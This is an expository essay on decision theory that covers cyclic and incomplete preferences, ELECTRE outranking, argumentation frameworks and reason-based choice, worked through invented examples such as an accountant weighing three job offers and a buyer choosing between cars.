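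A dictator may be less of a problem for an agent than for a society. Ferretti and colleagues' box-moving robot has one, since its top criterion prevails whenever two boxes differ on it, and this is how the robot meets the other four conditions. Unlike voters, reasons have no claim to equal treatment, and one reason may matter more than all the rest together. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, can reasonably let it determine their choice of lunch. The accountant, though, has said that her three reasons matter equally, so she can't justify a dictator in this way.

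She could also give up universality if her reasons always fit a suitable pattern. Bouyssou and colleagues mention one in which the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Some option then beats or ties with every other. Suppose the accountant is deciding how many days a week to work. Her salary favours five, her health three and her children four, and each reason counts more heavily against a number the further it is from the one it favours. Four days then beats both three and five.

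Cycles are also impossible when all the reasons are equally important and each is yes-or-no, meaning that it either favours an option or does not. Any reason that favours both options cancels out, so a majority comparison ranks options by how many reasons each has in its favour, and such totals cannot form a cycle, as with Lexi. Salary, by contrast, puts the accountant's offers on three levels, and a majority counts a difference of two levels the same as a difference of one.

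She could turn her reasons into yes-or-no questions by asking whether an offer pays at least £45,000, has a commute of under half an hour and scores at least 6 for interest. Each of the three offers then has two pros, so they tie. If she raises the salary threshold to £55,000, the hospital loses a pro and drops out of the tie. Using yes-or-no questions removes the cycle, but the result then depends on the thresholds she chooses.

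### Using strengths instead of rankings

Most people would tell the accountant to consider how much better each offer is. This gives up independence, since the size of a gap now matters. Suppose she would pay £2,000 a year for each extra mark of interest and £200 for each minute off her commute. The bank is then worth £60,000 + £12,000 − £10,000 = £62,000 to her. The hospital is worth £58,000 and the theatre £53,000. Ranking offers by a single score can't produce a cycle, however many reasons go into the score.

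The exchange rates are hard to find. At £500 a minute, the bank is worth £47,000, the hospital £55,000 and the theatre £45,500, so the hospital ranks first. An agent that has only rankings cannot tell which rate is right. But unlike an electorate, which has no overall preference before it votes, the agent may have some direct preferences between whole options. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that a person may already know that she prefers x to z and y to z, and need help only with x and y. Analysts use such judgments to set the parameters of their methods.

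Rankings can also serve as a crude measure of strength. Under the Borda method, the agent adds up each option's positions in the rankings, and the lowest total wins. The accountant's three original offers each come first once, second once and third once, so each totals 6. If she adds the clinic to the list, the hospital still has 6, but the bank has 7, the theatre 8 and the clinic 9. The hospital now wins because of an offer that nobody would take. A recruiter who wanted to fill the post at the bank could make it win in the same way, by adding a slightly worse job at another bank. Scores based on fixed exchange rates avoid this problem because adding the clinic doesn't change the hospital's score.

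### Outranking methods

Some analysts allow the cycles and deal with them afterwards. The best-known methods for this are the ELECTRE family, which Roy (1968) introduced in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples* for problems with many criteria. His main example is a company that rates a few dozen ideas for new products from 49 points of view. The method is meant to eliminate as many ideas as possible, so that the company can study the rest in more detail than it could afford for the full list.

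ELECTRE methods work in two steps, which Bouyssou calls construction and exploitation. (Exploitation here means using the comparisons to reach a recommendation, and has nothing to do with taking advantage of anyone.) In the original version, ELECTRE I, option A outranks option B if it passes two tests:

- Concordance: the criteria on which A is at least as good as B carry at least a share s of the total weight, where s is a threshold of one half or more.
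- Non-discordance: there is no criterion on which B is better than A by more than a veto threshold.

With equal weights and s = 0.6, each of the accountant's two-to-one majorities passes the concordance test, so if there are no vetoes, the three offers outrank one another in a cycle.

A veto can break the cycle. The theatre beats the bank on two counts but pays £20,000 less. If the accountant refuses to let any option outrank another that pays over £15,000 more, the theatre no longer outranks the bank. The bank doesn't outrank the theatre either, since it is better only on salary, so the two are incomparable.

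Vetoes and high thresholds do not rule out cycles in general. Bouyssou proved that ELECTRE I can produce any pattern of outranking, and that this remains true without vetoes for any threshold strictly between one half and one. Suppose there are ten options and ten reasons, and each reason ranks the options in the same circular order but starts from a different option. Every option then beats the next one in the circle on nine of the ten reasons, so even a threshold of 0.9 leaves a cycle. Only requiring unanimity makes outranking transitive, but it leaves most options incomparable.

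In the exploitation step, ELECTRE I looks for a kernel, a set of options in which no member outranks another and every option outside the set is outranked by some member. With the salary veto in place, the bank outranks the hospital and the hospital outranks the theatre, so the kernel consists of the bank and the theatre. The accountant can drop the hospital and look more closely at the other two.

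Without the veto there is no kernel, because no offer outranks both of the others. *Aide multicritère à la décision*, a set of university course slides on these methods, gives the usual remedy, which is to treat all the options in a cycle as tied and replace them with a single option. This gives the accountant a three-way tie between the original offers, which seems fair, but the remedy works badly once the clinic is added. The bank outranks the clinic, the clinic outranks the theatre and the theatre outranks the bank, so the clinic belongs to a cycle too. Merging all the options that these cycles connect ties the clinic with the hospital, even though the hospital is better on every count. To respect unanimity, the accountant would have to remove the clinic before applying the remedy.

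Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, list intransitivity among the weaknesses of the approach. They also reject the idea that an analyst must assume the decision maker already has a stable preference for the method to find. On that view, a cycle is an intermediate result showing that the reasons conflict, and the agent has no preference to act on until the exploitation step is complete. A money pump works only if the agent acts on the cycle before then.

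### The same wins as attacks

An argumentation framework can also represent the accountant's three comparisons. Each offer has one argument, and the argument for A attacks the argument for B whenever A is better on two of the three counts. The argument for the bank attacks the one for the hospital, which attacks the one for the theatre, which attacks the one for the bank.

This is Dung's ring of three, which has no stable extension. A stable extension is a kernel with "attacks" in place of "outranks", so ELECTRE I and stable semantics fail on this ring for the same reason. ELECTRE I then declares a tie, but under the grounded and preferred semantics the accountant has no accepted argument for any offer, so she is undecided and does not have a cyclic preference.

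An argument from outside the ring can end the indecision. *A Decision-Making approach where Argumentation added value tackles Social Choice deficiencies* (Bisquert, Croitoru and colleagues, 2019) gives a framework in which one member of a ring of three has an additional attacker. If the agent accepts that attacker, that member is defeated and the other two can be settled. Suppose the accountant learns that the theatre is about to close. This defeats the argument for the theatre, which was the only attack on the argument for the bank. She then accepts the argument for the bank, which defeats the argument for the hospital.

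An agent that counts reasons pair by pair treats each of the three wins as final, so its preferences form a cycle. It prefers the bank to the hospital, regardless of how either compares with the theatre. If the agent instead evaluates the whole framework at once, a win counts only if the winner can itself be defended. The same three wins then leave it undecided. The bank's win over the hospital doesn't establish a preference, because the theatre has an equally good case against the bank.

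A cautious semantics is therefore not enough to prevent a cycle. If the accountant builds a new framework for each pair, the framework for the bank and the hospital contains a single attack. Nothing attacks the argument for the bank, so every one of Dung's semantics accepts it. The other two pairs work the same way, so the three verdicts form the original cycle.

Suppose she has accepted the hospital's offer, and a recruiter then offers her switches between jobs, charging a fee for each. If she considers only the two jobs in front of her each time, she will pay for one switch after another until she is back where she started, as Gustafsson's academic did. If she keeps all three jobs in the framework, she has no accepted argument for switching, so she keeps her money, provided that she stays where she is when undecided.

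That proviso is a separate design choice, and it can go wrong. Under Amgoud and Vesic's statuses, all three offers in the ring would count as rejected, and staying unemployed, with no arguments for or against it, would rank above them all. An agent built this way is safe from the recruiter's trades, but someone can still manipulate her by telling her about another offer. If the bank and the hospital are the only offers, she takes the bank. A rival who wants the bank job can tell her about the theatre, which completes the ring, so she rejects all three offers and stays unemployed.

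## Reasons whose relevance depends on the options compared

The accountant applied the same three reasons to every pair of job offers, but people often consider different reasons for different pairs. Someone choosing between two cars with equally low emissions may not think about emissions, yet may think mainly about them when one of the cars pollutes heavily. If the relevant reasons change from pair to pair, an agent can have cyclic preferences even though it ranks its options consistently on any fixed set of reasons.

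Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, worked out when this happens. Their theory describes how an agent's preferences depend on the set of reasons that currently motivate the agent. It contains no attacks between arguments.

### From motivating reasons to preferences

In this theory, a reason is a proposition that is true of some options and false of others, such as "the car is fast". The reasons that affect an agent's preferences at a given time form the set M of motivating reasons. Dietrich and List leave open how a reason gets into M. The agent may only have to be able to conceive of it, or may have to understand it vividly or pay attention to it. Their example is a policy maker who knows that invading an oil-producing country would lead to war, but has no real sense of what a war involves. As long as cheap oil is her only motivating reason, she may prefer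 the invasion to investing in renewable energy, but she may change her mind once the prospect of war motivates her too.

For each set M that is psychologically possible, the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the options, written ≽_M. So the theory gives the agent a whole family of rankings, of which it holds one at a time. Two axioms connect them:

- Axiom 1: if the same motivating reasons are true of x and y, the agent is indifferent between x and y.
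- Axiom 2: if further reasons become motivating, but none of them is true of x or y, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same.

Axiom 2 implies that someone who starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux shouldn't change their preference between two restaurants that serve no wine. Dietrich and List consider a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant without an alcohol licence, but reverses this preference once wine matters to him. They reply that he must have started to care about a second reason at the same time, such as the sophistication of the food, and that this reason is true of one of the restaurants. That is plausible here, but a hidden second reason could explain away almost any counterexample to the axiom.

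Their Theorem 1 states that an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if one weighing relation, ≥, over combinations of reasons generates all its rankings. For every M and all options x and y:

x ≽_M y if and only if {R in M : R is true of x} ≥ {R in M : R is true of y}

The hard part is to show that the agent always ranks the same two combinations, S and T, in the same way. Suppose that under M, exactly the reasons in S are true of x and exactly those in T are true of y. Under another set, M′, the same holds of two other options, x′ and y′. Every reason in S or T belongs to both M and M′, so by Axiom 2 the agent can drop all the reasons that M and M′ don't share without affecting either comparison. Once it has done so, x and x′ have the same motivating reasons, and so do y and y′. By Axiom 1 the agent is indifferent within each of these pairs, so it must rank x and y as it ranks x′ and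 y′. (The proof assumes that the overlap of two possible motivating sets is itself possible.)

An agent might compare health care systems by whether everyone has access (reason A) and whether the system is cheap for the agent (reason C). When both reasons motivate the agent, it prefers an expensive system that covers everyone to a cheap one that leaves people out. When only C motivates it, its preference reverses. A single weighing relation, {A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅, generates both preferences. The agent could give A two points and C one point, then score each system by adding the points of the motivating reasons it satisfies.

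### Three cars

Point totals make a weighing relation transitive, but Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee this. Dietrich and List show it with a market that offers only three cars: a Monster Hummer, which is fast and big, a Sports Beetle, which is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Family Hybrid, which is big and environmentally friendly. An agent might rank them as follows:

| Motivating reasons | Ranking |
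|---|---|
| fast, big, green | Hummer ∼ Beetle ∼ Hybrid |
| fast, big | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| big, green | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle |
| fast, green | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| fast | Hummer ∼ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| big | Hummer ∼ Hybrid ≻ Beetle |
| green | Beetle ∼ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| none | Hummer ∼ Beetle ∼ Hybrid |

Every row is complete and transitive, and the family satisfies both axioms. Axiom 2 is easy to satisfy here because each of the three reasons is true of at least one car in any pair.

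The weighing relation behind the table is cyclic. In the second row, the Beetle's only motivating reason is speed and the Hybrid's is size, so {fast} > {big}. In the third row, the Hummer's is size and the Beetle's is greenness, so {big} > {green}. In the fourth row, the Hybrid's is greenness and the Hummer's is speed, so {green} > {fast}.

No single row shows the conflict, because the agent never has to rank all three of these combinations in the same row. The agent would have to if the market also included a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, such as the Ferrari, old diesel van and Eco-Prius that Dietrich and List suggest. If all three reasons motivated the agent, its ranking of these cars would be transitive by assumption, and so would its ranking of the three reasons.

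Theorem 2 generalises this. Dietrich and List call a set of possible reasons weakly independent if, for every combination of reasons that can be true together, exactly those reasons are true of some option. In the car example, this also requires a car with none of the three qualities, for which they suggest a Trabant. If the reasons are weakly independent, an agent satisfies the two axioms if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates its rankings.

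### How the cycle reaches the agent's choices

As long as M stays fixed, a cyclic weighing relation does no harm to the agent's preferences between cars. Dietrich and List point out that this changes if the comparison itself determines M. Suppose the buyer looks at two cars at a time and considers only the reasons that distinguish them:

| Comparison | Shared quality, ignored | Reasons that count | Preferred car |
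|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle and Hybrid | green | fast, big | Beetle |
| Hybrid and Hummer | big | fast, green | Hybrid |
| Hummer and Beetle | fast | big, green | Hummer |

The buyer prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, the Hybrid to the Hummer and the Hummer to the Beetle, though the cars don't change between comparisons.

Ignoring what two options have in common, as the Discri rule does with shared pros and cons, can change this buyer's preference, because the shared quality affects how much the others matter. The Beetle and the Hybrid tie when the buyer considers all three reasons, but the Beetle wins when the buyer leaves out greenness, which both cars have.

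Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, state a stronger axiom that excludes this. Under the axiom, further motivating reasons never change the preference between two options if each of those reasons is true of both or of neither. They call the resulting weighing relation separable. A buyer who satisfied this axiom could safely ignore qualities that two options share, since each pairwise preference would be the same as if the buyer considered all three reasons, and those preferences are transitive. But Dietrich and List don't generally require it, because it rules out cases in which the force of one reason depends on which others are present.

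Separability does not prevent cyclic preferences if a buyer also overlooks some of the differences between the cars. Suppose another buyer gives one point for each quality, so that her weighing relation is complete, transitive and separable. She thinks only of speed when comparing the Beetle with the Hybrid, only of emissions when comparing the Hybrid with the Hummer, and only of size when comparing the Hummer with the Beetle. She then has the same cyclic preferences as the first buyer, although she would be indifferent between the cars if she considered all three reasons. To rule out such cycles, one needs to know what brings a reason to the agent's attention, which the weighing relation does not specify.

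### Two ways a menu can matter

The options on offer can affect which reasons are true of an option, as well as which reasons motivate the agent. For example, a yoghurt can be the cheapest on one shelf but not on another. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) builds both effects into a theory of choice. In a context K, a set M(K) of properties motivates the agent. The agent perceives each option as the bundle of those properties it has in K, and chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest in a fixed preference relation over bundles.

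They call motivation context-variant if M(K) differs between contexts, and context-related if M(K) includes properties that depend on the context, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display. Four guests choosing from a fruit basket illustrate the possible combinations. Bonnie is greedy and always takes a largest fruit. Pauline is polite and avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, but otherwise takes a largest one. Coco has no preference unless the smell of chocolate-covered fruit makes him hungry, and then he takes a largest fruit. William chooses as Pauline does unless he smells chocolate, and then he chooses as Bonnie does.

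| | One small apple, one big banana | Two small apples, one big banana | The second basket plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie (neither) | banana | banana | banana |
| Pauline (context-related) | banana | an apple | an apple |
| Coco (context-variant) | either | any | banana |
| William (both) | banana | an apple | banana |

Only Bonnie satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. Pauline takes an apple when there are two and the banana when there is only one apple, although she could have had either fruit both times. She cares about politeness first and size second in both cases, but taking an apple is polite only when there are two. Coco's interests change, while the relevant properties of the fruit stay the same.

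Dietrich and List associate the first pattern with sophisticated rationality and the second with bounded rationality, though they do not claim that this always holds. An observer would find the distinction hard to apply, because Dietrich and List also proved that any choices their theory can explain have a context-invariant explanation. Coco, for instance, would choose exactly as before if he always cared about both the size of a fruit and the presence of chocolate, but preferred bigger fruit only when there was chocolate. Decoy effects, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, also fit either description.

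Deciding between two such explanations requires other evidence. Dietrich and List suggest asking people what they considered, measuring their responses to particular properties, or testing predictions in new contexts, where explanations that fit all past choices may predict different choices.

### Sen on consistency

Pauline is modelled on a dinner guest described by the economist Amartya Sen, who never takes the largest slice of cake. When the host offers a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. The guest has followed one simple rule of manners, but has chosen small over medium and then medium over small, which violates the weak axiom.

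Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The same two choices would suggest inconsistency in a guest who had no manners and just wanted as much cake as possible.

Someone can also satisfy the weak axiom while breaking their own rule. Suppose the polite guest takes the medium slice on both occasions. This breaks the guest's rule on the first occasion, when the medium slice was the largest. A test that looks only at choices would still pass this guest, even though it fails a guest who follows the rule.

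Manners concern the act of taking, and the guest may be delighted if the host hands over the largest slice unasked. Sen (1997) argued more generally in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A menu can also matter because it provides information. A diner who would choose chicken over steak may switch to steak on seeing frog's legs on the menu, because they suggest a better kitchen.

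Sen's argument still leaves some patterns of choice unacceptable, because an observer who knows an agent's aims can judge whether its choices fit them. This is easier to judge for an agent that derives its preferences from arguments than for a silent dinner guest, as long as the agent keeps an honest record of the arguments it used. The buyer who thought of a different quality each time would find three one-sided comparisons in her record and would probably want to correct them, while Pauline would find nothing she wanted to change in hers.

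### Temkin's comparative view

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks the nature of goodness allows a factor's relevance to vary between comparisons, even when no one's attention lapses. *Reply to Persson* (2014) contrasts two views of goodness. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, and a number or range of numbers can represent its goodness. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's goodness may vary with the alternative it is compared with.

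One of the cases Temkin discusses is the Mere Addition Paradox, due to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Here it is with invented levels of well-being for two groups of equal size:

| Outcome | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | does not exist |
| A+ | 100 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 |

A+ contains inequality, but only because it includes extra people whose lives are worth living and whose existence harms nobody. Many would therefore say that the inequality isn't objectionable when A+ is compared with A, and that A+ is no worse than A. B contains the same people as A+, and when these two are compared the inequality does count against A+, so B is better. But many judge A better than B, because everyone in A is so well off. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is no worse than A.

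In Dietrich and List's terms, inequality is a motivating reason in one comparison involving A+ but not in the other. This explanation casts doubt only on principles that connect different comparisons. As Temkin (2014) points out in a reply to another critic, it gives no reason to doubt that if A is exactly as good as B, then B is exactly as good as A.

In *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical review of Temkin's book, Voorhoeve (2013) separates the claim that goodness is sometimes comparative from the claim that people's intuitions about cases give reason to doubt transitivity. The main reply to Temkin concerns the step from the first claim to the second. In *Essentially Comparative Value Does Not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield (2016) argues that comparative value, on its most plausible interpretations, may be necessary for intransitivity but is not sufficient. In Handfield's example, the value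 of a fine meal may depend partly on which other meals were possible, but that alone doesn't make "better than" intransitive.

The three populations show that a ranking can depend on the menu without being intransitive. Suppose the relevance of inequality depends on the whole set of available outcomes. If all three are available, choosing B would avoid the inequality in A+ without anyone failing to exist, so the inequality counts against A+ in every comparison. The ranking from best to worst is then A, B, A+. If only A and A+ are available, the inequality doesn't count, and A+ is no worse than A. The ranking of A and A+ depends on the menu, as Pauline's ranking of apples and bananas does, but within each menu it is transitive. To get an intransitive ranking of all three, Temkin needs relevance to depend on the pair being compared, even when the third outcome is also available.

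Nor does every cycle need comparative value. The accountant's cycle came from counting majorities, although the merits of her three job offers were fixed.

### Describing the options more finely

One could also deny that these are violations. If taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different option from taking it when it isn't, Sen's guest never reverses a preference. The philosopher John Broome has examined this strategy most closely, using the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering and stay at home.

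Split "staying at home" in two, according to what Maurice has turned down, and the cycle becomes a line:

home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down the mountains

But redescribing options in this way can make anyone's choices consistent. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović sets out Broome's worry that this leaves requirements such as transitivity vacuous. A formal version in Dietrich and List's 2016 paper replaces every option x with a pair (x, K), where K is the context in which x is available. With ten original options and every possible menu as a context, there are 5,120 new options. Each occurs in only one context, so no two choices can conflict. Conditions that compare choices from different menus are therefore trivially satisfied, and any behaviour fits some preference relation.

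Broome's remedy is to count two options as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice passes this test if cowardice is a good enough reason for such a preference. The first car buyer probably fails it, because removing her cycle this way would require her to prefer a Beetle bought after turning down a Hybrid to the same Beetle bought after turning down a Hummer, and it is hard to see why she should.

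This remedy conflicts with the view that rationality is only a matter of consistency. David Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason in itself, and many decision theorists accept a moderate version of his view, on which a single preference can't be irrational but a combination of preferences can. Broome argues that the moderate version is unstable. It needs a rule for individuating options, because transitivity excludes nothing without one. But his rule makes some single preferences irrational because of their content, namely those between options that don't differ in any way that could justify a preference.

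*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderates. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. On this view, Maurice's options differ if the difference matters to him, whether or not it ought to. Preferences can then violate transitivity, because not every difference matters to every agent. The car buyer cares about speed, size and emissions. None of these reasons is about the car she turned down, so her three cars remain three options and her preferences really are cyclic.

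The defence works only with an independent check on what matters to the agent, because otherwise someone caught in a cycle could always claim afterwards to care about what they had turned down. Dietrich and List compare such moves to the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's proposal of an extra planet, Vulcan, to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory. As a safeguard, they propose specifying in advance which properties could plausibly matter, leaving out such things as whether a yoghurt label has an even number of letters, and then checking whether the agent's choices fit. We can test Maurice's reason in a similar way. If turning down the mountains is cowardly, he has to explain why it isn't cowardly to turn them down for Rome.

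## Incomplete orderings: conflicts that the arguments do not settle

Maurice had a preference between any two of his options, but some other agents consider every argument they can find about two options and still prefer neither. They may be indifferent, or the options may be incomparable, in which case the ranking has a gap.

### How conflicts turn into gaps

The tenant who could not say whether the short walk or the low rent was the stronger reason had such a conflict. Grounded semantics accepts neither argument. Preferred semantics lets the tenant accept either one but, as *Value-based Argumentation* points out, gives no reason to choose one over the other.

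The tenant can rank reasons of the same kind. Saving £200 a month is a stronger reason than saving £100, and a ten-minute walk is a stronger reason than a twenty-minute walk. But the tenant may have no way to rank savings against walks. The strengths are then only partly ordered, and dilemmas arise only between reasons of different kinds.

The two flats tie under Amgoud and Vesic's scheme, so a dilemma between arguments doesn't necessarily make the options incomparable. A more cautious tenant could rank the flats separately in each preferred extension, and treat one as at least as good as the other only if every extension agrees. Since the extensions disagree, this tenant can't rank either flat as at least as good as the other, and the ordering is incomplete.

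### Values without a fixed order

People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do, because they rank values differently. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) models this by adding values to Dung's frameworks. Each argument has one value, which accepting the argument would promote or defend. An audience is an ordering of the values. For a given audience, argument a defeats argument b if a attacks b and the audience does not rank b's value above a's.

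Bench-Capon's example is a dispute about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides accept that the policies would have these effects, and both think equality and enterprise are good. The two arguments attack each other, and the outcome depends on the ordering:

| Ordering of values | Successful attack | Conclusion |
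|---|---|---|
| Equality above enterprise | "raise" defeats "lower" | raise taxes |
| Enterprise above equality | "lower" defeats "raise" | lower taxes |
| None | each defeats the other | undecided |

The framework does not favour either ordering of the two values, so it leaves the two policies unranked for someone who cares about both values but has never ranked one above the other. Bench-Capon, however, treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, so nobody can reject a fact by preferring equality to it.

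Unranked values don't always leave a gap. In another of Bench-Capon's examples, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. Each of these arguments attacks the one above it:

- A (life): Hal may use someone else's property to save his life.
- B (property): it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights.
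- C (property): Hal does not infringe them if he compensates her.
- D (life): nobody should die for being too poor to pay, so Hal need not compensate her.

If property ranks above life, D cannot defeat C, so C defeats B and the agent accepts A, C and D. If life ranks above property, D defeats C, so B is undefeated. B cannot defeat A, however, so the agent accepts A, B and D. Hal may therefore take the insulin on either ordering, and only the question of compensation remains open.

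By Bench-Capon's definition, an attack succeeds when neither value ranks above the other. If an agent with no ordering applied this to all four arguments at once, D would defeat C, and B would survive and defeat A. The agent would conclude that Hal was not justified, although both orderings imply that he was. To find out what its values do settle, the agent should evaluate the arguments under every ordering and keep the conclusions that all the orderings share. The number of orderings grows quickly, from two for two values to 120 for five.

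Values can even settle some rings of three arguments, in which Dung's semantics accept nothing. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon considered a ring where A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, and only B and C share a value. The agent accepts A on both orderings of the two values. If A's value ranks higher, C cannot defeat A. If it ranks lower, A's attack on B fails, so B survives and defeats C. This depends on arguments sharing values. If every argument has its own value, then for each argument that has an attacker, there is some ordering on which the agent rejects it.

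### The small-improvement test

The usual test for a gap is to improve one option slightly, as with the extra statue in the choice between the pyramids and the panda. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

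Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and gives its general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. In Chang's example, A is a career in corporate law, B is a career in philosophy, and A+ is the legal career with an extra $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) traces a version about preferences to 1958, when Duncan Luce attributed it to Howard Raiffa.

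A person's choices can fit this pattern without any gap in their preferences, though. Suppose the coffee drinker who dislikes sugar can't taste a difference of fewer than ten grains. Let A be a cup with twelve grains, B a cup with six and A+ a cup with none. The drinker is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A. One way to rule out this kind of insensitivity is to try larger improvements. The drinker has a preference between any two cups that differ by at least ten grains, while someone choosing a career may stay undecided after a pay rise that nobody could overlook.

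In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) suggests comparing a fixed adventurous career with a secure one whose income varies continuously. The secure career is better at very high incomes and worse at very low ones. If the careers could always be ranked or tied, at most one income would make them equally good. The small-improvement argument suggests instead that there is a range of incomes at which neither career is better.

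### What is true inside the band

Philosophers have four main explanations of this band:

| Explanation | Is either career better, or are they equally good? |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | one of these is true, but we don't know which |
| Incommensurability (Raz) | all of these are false |
| Parity (Chang) | all of these are false, but a fourth relation holds |
| Vagueness (Broome) | it is indeterminate which is true |

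Chang argues against the explanation from ignorance by comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea. You might judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It's hard to see what you could be ignorant of. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that your memory of one drink may fade before you taste the other. Chang replied with an example of two dresses that you can see side by side.

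People are authorities on their own tastes, however, but they may not be authorities on which career is better. For such cases, Chang describes a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is better. This makes ignorance a less plausible explanation, but a careful committee can still be wrong.

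Raz and Chang agree that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but Chang argues that the two may still be comparable. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo stand in none of these three relations with respect to creativity. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that such a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. A fourth relation must then hold between Mozart and Michelangelo, which Chang calls parity.

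This looks like the ancient paradox which concludes that a man with no hair isn't bald, because removing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang denies that the argument depends on vagueness in this way, but the similarity is one reason to take Broome's explanation seriously.

Broome starts from the edges of the band, which seem blurred. There is no exact income at which the secure career stops being better. Near the top edge, it is false that the adventurous career is better, but not quite false that the secure one is. Broome thinks this advantage is enough to make the secure career better, and he calls the general rule the collapsing principle. If you had to award a prize to the better career, he argues, you would give it to the secure one without hesitating. But if the secure career is better there, that income lies above the band, not on its edge. So a band in which neither career is better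 must have sharp edges. If the edges are blurred, it must be vague throughout the band which career is better.

Broome later conceded in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, that the collapsing principle has exceptions. The philosopher Luke Elson prefers large countries for his holidays, but doesn't care about size otherwise. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might count as better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

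Broome calls Elson's preference highly contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases. He adds that the secure career's standing seems to improve steadily as its income rises through the band. Vagueness explains this easily, because more and more ways of making "better" precise favour the secure career. He admits that neither point is conclusive.

An agent that records its arguments has some evidence about why its ordering has gaps. If the open question is whether the lease includes heating, the agent lacks a fact that the landlord may be able to supply. If the only open question is how to rank equality against enterprise, no further facts about taxes will settle it.

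### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a rational agent ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory for agents that can't compare every pair of gambles. Duarte (2026) recalls in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* that Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal.

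A single utility function can't represent a gap in an agent's preferences, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other. The function can give a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers, but it will also rank the pairs that the agent leaves unranked.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, solved this with a set of functions. Suppose an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms, apart from completeness. If the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all gambles p and q:

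p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. The agent has a gap between p and q when one function in the set ranks p higher and another ranks q higher. Dubra and colleagues also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) obtains a similar result without gambles for a finite list of options. Aryal notes that, in this case, finitely many linear inequalities describe all the admissible functions.

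For an agent that weighs reasons, each acceptable weighting provides one utility function. Suppose a woman scores careers for income and fulfilment, and thinks that income deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight:

| Career | Income | Fulfilment | Total at 40% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 80 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Law, better paid | 85 | 30 | 52 | 57.5 | 63 |
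| Clarinet | 20 | 90 | 62 | 55 | 48 |

Her preferences fit the small-improvement pattern. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original because its total is higher on every weighting. But she has no preference between the clarinet and either legal career, because both legal careers have lower totals than the clarinet at 40% and higher totals at 60%.

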